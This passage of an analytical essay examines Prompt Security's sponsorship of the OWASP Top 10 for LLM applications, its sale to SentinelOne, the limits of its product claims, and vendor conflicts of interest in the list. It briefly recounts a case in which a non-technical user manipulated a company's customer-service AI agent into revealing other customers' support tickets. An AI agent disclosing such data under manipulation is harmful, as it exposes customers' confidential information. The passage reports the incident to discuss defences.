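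Harang had no quarrel with the content of the misinformation entry, but doubted that the subject belonged on a list of security risks. OWASP then raised it two places, arguing that wrong answers now often lead to wrong actions because software acts on what the model produces. That is a good reason for developers to worry about false output. Whether it makes a model's accidental errors a security problem depends on whether security requires an attacker, and counting incidents can't settle that.

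## Prompt Security as sponsor and public advocate

Many of the volunteers behind the list work for companies that sell protection against the risks it ranks. Since November 2024, some of those companies have helped fund the project. Prompt Security was one of the first sponsors, and it has used the list and Golan's part in it to promote its product.

### Sponsorship

OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme on 19 November 2024, in the same press release that announced the 2025 edition of the Top 10. The OWASP Foundation already gave the project some operational support, but the project wanted more money for research, guidance and education. The programme had eleven inaugural sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and Prompt Security. Golan called the Top 10 "an indispensable resource" for organisations facing threats from generative AI and said Prompt Security was "excited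 to deepen our commitment as an official sponsor".

At February 2026 prices, Prompt Security would have paid $7,500 a year for its OWASP sponsorship, a small fee for a company with venture funding. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* listed prices from $7,500 to $35,000 a year, depending on the sponsorship level (silver or gold) and the size of the company, with a discount for startups that had less than $30 million in venture funding. Prompt Security had raised $23 million and is listed among OWASP's silver sponsors.

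Sponsors get publicity in return. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* lists benefits that include a logo on the project's website and in everything it produces, a badge for the sponsor's own website, and joint webinars. In the 2024 release, OWASP also recommended sponsorship as a way to improve a company's reputation as a "thought leader". OWASP (2025) added nine sponsors the following April, and nearly all of them sell security products or services.

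In March 2026, OWASP (2026) named Prompt Security as one of five "sponsor alumni" that larger companies had bought. SentinelOne, which sells software that detects attacks on corporate networks and devices, bought it. It is unclear whether SentinelOne took over the sponsorship. Under OWASP's rules, a sponsor's new owner has 60 days to notify the project and pay the rate for the larger company.

The word "alumni" doesn't settle whether SentinelOne sponsors the project, because F5 acquired another of the five, Calypso AI, and OWASP welcomed F5 as a new sponsor in the same release. OWASP did not name SentinelOne as a sponsor in that release or in its September 2026 announcement, but neither listed every sponsor. In May 2026, OWASP's page of silver sponsors still carried Golan's statements and did not mention SentinelOne. The project's home page shows sponsors only as logos. SentinelOne probably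 doesn't sponsor the project, but OWASP hasn't confirmed this.

### The sale to SentinelOne

Prompt Security launched in January 2024 with $5 million from investors led by Hetz Ventures. It announced another $18 million on 20 November, the day after OWASP announced the sponsors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Prompt Security secures $18M to enhance enterprise protection against generative AI risks* (2024), Jump Capital led that round, and both Okta and F5 took part.

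SentinelOne agreed to buy the company on 5 August 2025 and completed the purchase a month later. SentinelOne didn't disclose the price at first. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited a report in Globes, an Israeli newspaper, that put the price at $250 million to $300 million, and VentureBeat later used an estimate of $250 million.

SentinelOne's own filings give lower figures than the press estimates and are much better evidence. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed just after the sale closed, SentinelOne reported paying about $180 million in cash and shares. Its later annual report valued the total at $160.2 million, including $133.6 million in cash. The difference between the two filings may come from accounting rules, since a buyer usually records shares as pay, not as part of the purchase price, if employees must stay to earn them. The press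 estimates may have included such payments, or they may have been too high.

In the annual report, SentinelOne also valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and its customer relationships at $1.6 million. Most of the rest of the price was goodwill, which SentinelOne attributed mainly to the staff and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. SentinelOne therefore seems to have paid far more for the team of about 50 people and its prospects than for the existing customers.

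### The product and the list

Prompt Security's software for employees runs as a browser extension or a small program on their computers and detects the AI tools they use. Golan told Okta that an administrator can see who sent which prompt to which tool, and when. The administrator can set different rules for different groups of staff, and the software can log, change or block a prompt that breaks them. If someone pastes a customer's details into ChatGPT, for example, the software can remove them before the prompt leaves the company. The logs also need protection, because they may contain the same confidential text.

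For applications that a company builds itself, the software checks each prompt and reply to stop attacks and leaks as they happen. Golan described this as "a sort of firewall for GenAI". Prompt Security also offers Prompt Fuzzer, an open-source tool for assessing AI vulnerabilities. A fuzzer sends a program many varied inputs to find ones that cause unintended behavior.

Prompt Security ends its guide to the 2025 list by claiming that its product "safeguards systems against all of these vulnerabilities and threats". Its examples are blocking prompt injections, preventing chatbots from leaking sensitive data, and watching for abnormal use that could overload a model. Software that inspects prompts and replies could plausibly help with all three.

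The claim is much less convincing for supply chain risks and poisoning. A developer who downloads a corrupted model has made the mistake before anyone sends a prompt. The guide recommends vetting suppliers, checking file signatures and tracking where training data came from, and inspecting prompts does none of these. The software might catch a poisoned model's reply if it looked suspicious, but an attacker could train the model to give harmful replies that look ordinary. Misinformation is similarly difficult, because software can't reliably flag a false answer without a way to check the facts. The product probably helps with about half the list, which would still be useful to a customer who understood the limits.

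The company has used Golan's core team membership in its marketing from the start. In its January 2024 launch announcement, Prompt Security mentioned the membership three times: in the company description, in a section about OWASP, and in Golan's biography. SiliconANGLE repeated it when reporting the $18 million round, and it is still in his SC Media biography. The credential is good evidence that Golan knew the subject early, but little evidence of how well the product works. In the guide, last updated in August 2026, the company describes his role in the list but doesn't mention that it has sponsored the project.

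### Golan's case for AI security

Golan's most consistent argument is about shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved or can't see. In SiliconANGLE's *Prompt Security raises $5M to ensure LLMs don’t give up corporate secrets* (2024), he said employees have strong incentives to share company data with these tools because the tools make their work easier. He saw "a significant probability" that providers would train future models on the data, which those models might then reveal to outsiders.

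A secret gets out this way only if the provider trains on the text, the model memorises it and someone extracts it. Golan told VentureBeat that about 40% of the more than 12,000 AI apps his company had catalogued train on users' data by default. An obscure app counts as much as ChatGPT in that figure, so it doesn't show how much company data goes to tools that train on it. His argument is stronger as a point about control, because an employer can't check providers' terms if it doesn't know which tools its staff use.

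In November 2024, SiliconANGLE reported Prompt Security's finding that the average enterprise used 67 generative AI tools, almost 90% of them without proper licensing or approval. If these figures came from the company's own customers, they may be too high for businesses in general, since businesses that suspect a problem are more likely to buy the product. VentureBeat cited IBM data from 2025 in which breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, 16% more than the average breach. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, since companies that fail to control AI tools may also be slow to notice a breach.

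Golan doesn't think employers should respond by banning AI. In 2024, he called adopting it "key to business survival". He told VentureBeat in November 2025 that many customers had discovered dozens of unmanaged AI services, and that removing sensitive data from prompts let employees keep using them. This approach is sensible, especially if about 50 new AI apps appear every day, as he has said, because a list of banned sites would soon be out of date. It also suits Prompt Security, whose market grows as its customers use more AI.

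In the same interview, he described his decision to build "a category, not a feature". He thought that a company selling only protection against prompt injection or data leaks would reach a dead end, so he presented Prompt Security as a control layer for how people, agents and applications interact with LLMs. The reasons he gave were mostly commercial. A new category let the company "create a budget instead of fighting for it" and charge for a whole platform. There is also a technical case for this approach, since one system that reads all the traffic can apply the same rules everywhere.

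Elsewhere in the interview, Golan said that the most successful security chiefs present AI security to their executives as an extension of existing data protection, rather than as an experimental budget line. This advice is in tension with the idea that AI security is a separate category, and so is the sale of Prompt Security. The company is now part of a platform that also protects devices, identities and cloud systems, and VentureBeat listed similar purchases by Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Tenable. The buyers seem to have expected customers to want the technology alongside their other security products.

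His most vivid example comes from a large, highly regulated company that he didn't name. The company took the usual security precautions and launched an AI agent to answer customers' questions. Within weeks, a user with no technical skill got the agent to reveal other customers' support tickets and internal case summaries. Golan concluded that AI "democratizes" risk, because people can now attack a system with ordinary language. He said that Prompt Security then sped up its work on detecting prompt injection and preventing leaks between customers.

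Nobody can check the story without knowing the company, but it closely resembles attacks that OWASP describes. It also supports checking the user's permissions before fetching any tickets, which is a different remedy from the one Golan emphasised. Software that detects suspicious conversations would be a useful second defence, for instance if a developer had made a mistake in the permissions.

Golan has said less about agents in general. In SentinelOne's August 2025 press release announcing the sale, he said that the risks of generative and agentic AI were "rapidly shifting from theoretical to operational". Prompt Security has since given agents more attention. By August 2026, it offered a tool for tracking an organisation's use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and another for securing OpenClaw and similar agents. It had also published articles that year on how agents create more opportunities for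 attack.

Golan also writes for SC Media and hosts PromptCast, a podcast about AI and security. His SC Media biography calls him a prominent keynote speaker but names no events. The VentureBeat interview appears to be his most recent long public statement.

### The conflict of interest

Golan's company paid to support a list he had helped to write, and others in the project have similar ties. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. When Fujitsu became a sponsor in March 2026, the head of its security research laboratory said the company contributed to OWASP's guidelines and used the project's work to develop its own security products.

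Many of the people who know the attacks best work for companies that sell defences, so OWASP could hardly exclude them. But they may favour the risks their products address, or describe a problem so that a product looks like the natural solution.

There is little sign that Prompt Security's money had this effect. OWASP announced the sponsorship with the finished 2025 edition, and it already counted the company among its alumni five months before the 2026 edition. Golan's known work on the list came before any payment. The list has never had a separate entry for shadow AI, although half of the company's product deals with it. Much of OWASP's advice, such as least privilege, concerns application design, and developers can follow it without buying anything from Prompt Security.

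Prompt injection is the more awkward case. It stayed first on the OWASP list in 2026 despite a low incident count, and VentureBeat described Prompt Security as known for defending against it. There are good technical reasons for the ranking, but a voter who sells protection against prompt injection would have a motive to put it first even if those reasons were weak.

OWASP's main safeguard is that anyone can contribute without paying. OWASP also states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance". If the project keeps to this, a company can't pay to have a risk ranked higher. The rule doesn't cover influence through unpaid work such as Golan's. A security vendor has much more reason than a hospital that uses a chatbot to let its staff spend time on the list. OWASP doesn't say how many contributors to the 2026 edition work for vendors.

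Voting keeps any single company from deciding the order, but it protects less against a bias that most vendors share. Such a bias may explain the low vote for misinformation, which often involves no attacker. The incident data now provide a partial check on such bias. OWASP says sponsorship supports data gathering, among other things, so vendors may be helping to pay for evidence that can correct their own votes.

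During public review, outsiders can challenge a misleading definition or poor advice, but they are less likely to notice a missing risk that nobody had a commercial reason to propose. Free licensing lets people read and reuse the list without becoming anyone's customer. It also makes it easy for vendors to use the list in marketing, whether or not their claims are true.

Some sponsors interpret the list in ways that suit their products. In OWASP's September 2026 press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. He was exaggerating, because OWASP had more confidence in the rank of sensitive information disclosure.

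OWASP also runs a directory of security products, the *AI Security Landscape*, which users can filter by the risks in the Top 10. It contains 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones, under a notice that the directory is not "a comprehensive list or an endorsement". But many of the descriptions read like advertising. Fiddler AI's entry advertises "the industry's fastest guardrails", and Aqua Security's describes its product as addressing the vulnerabilities in the Top 10. A buyer who filters the directory by prompt injection could easily mistake a product's listing for evidence that it works.
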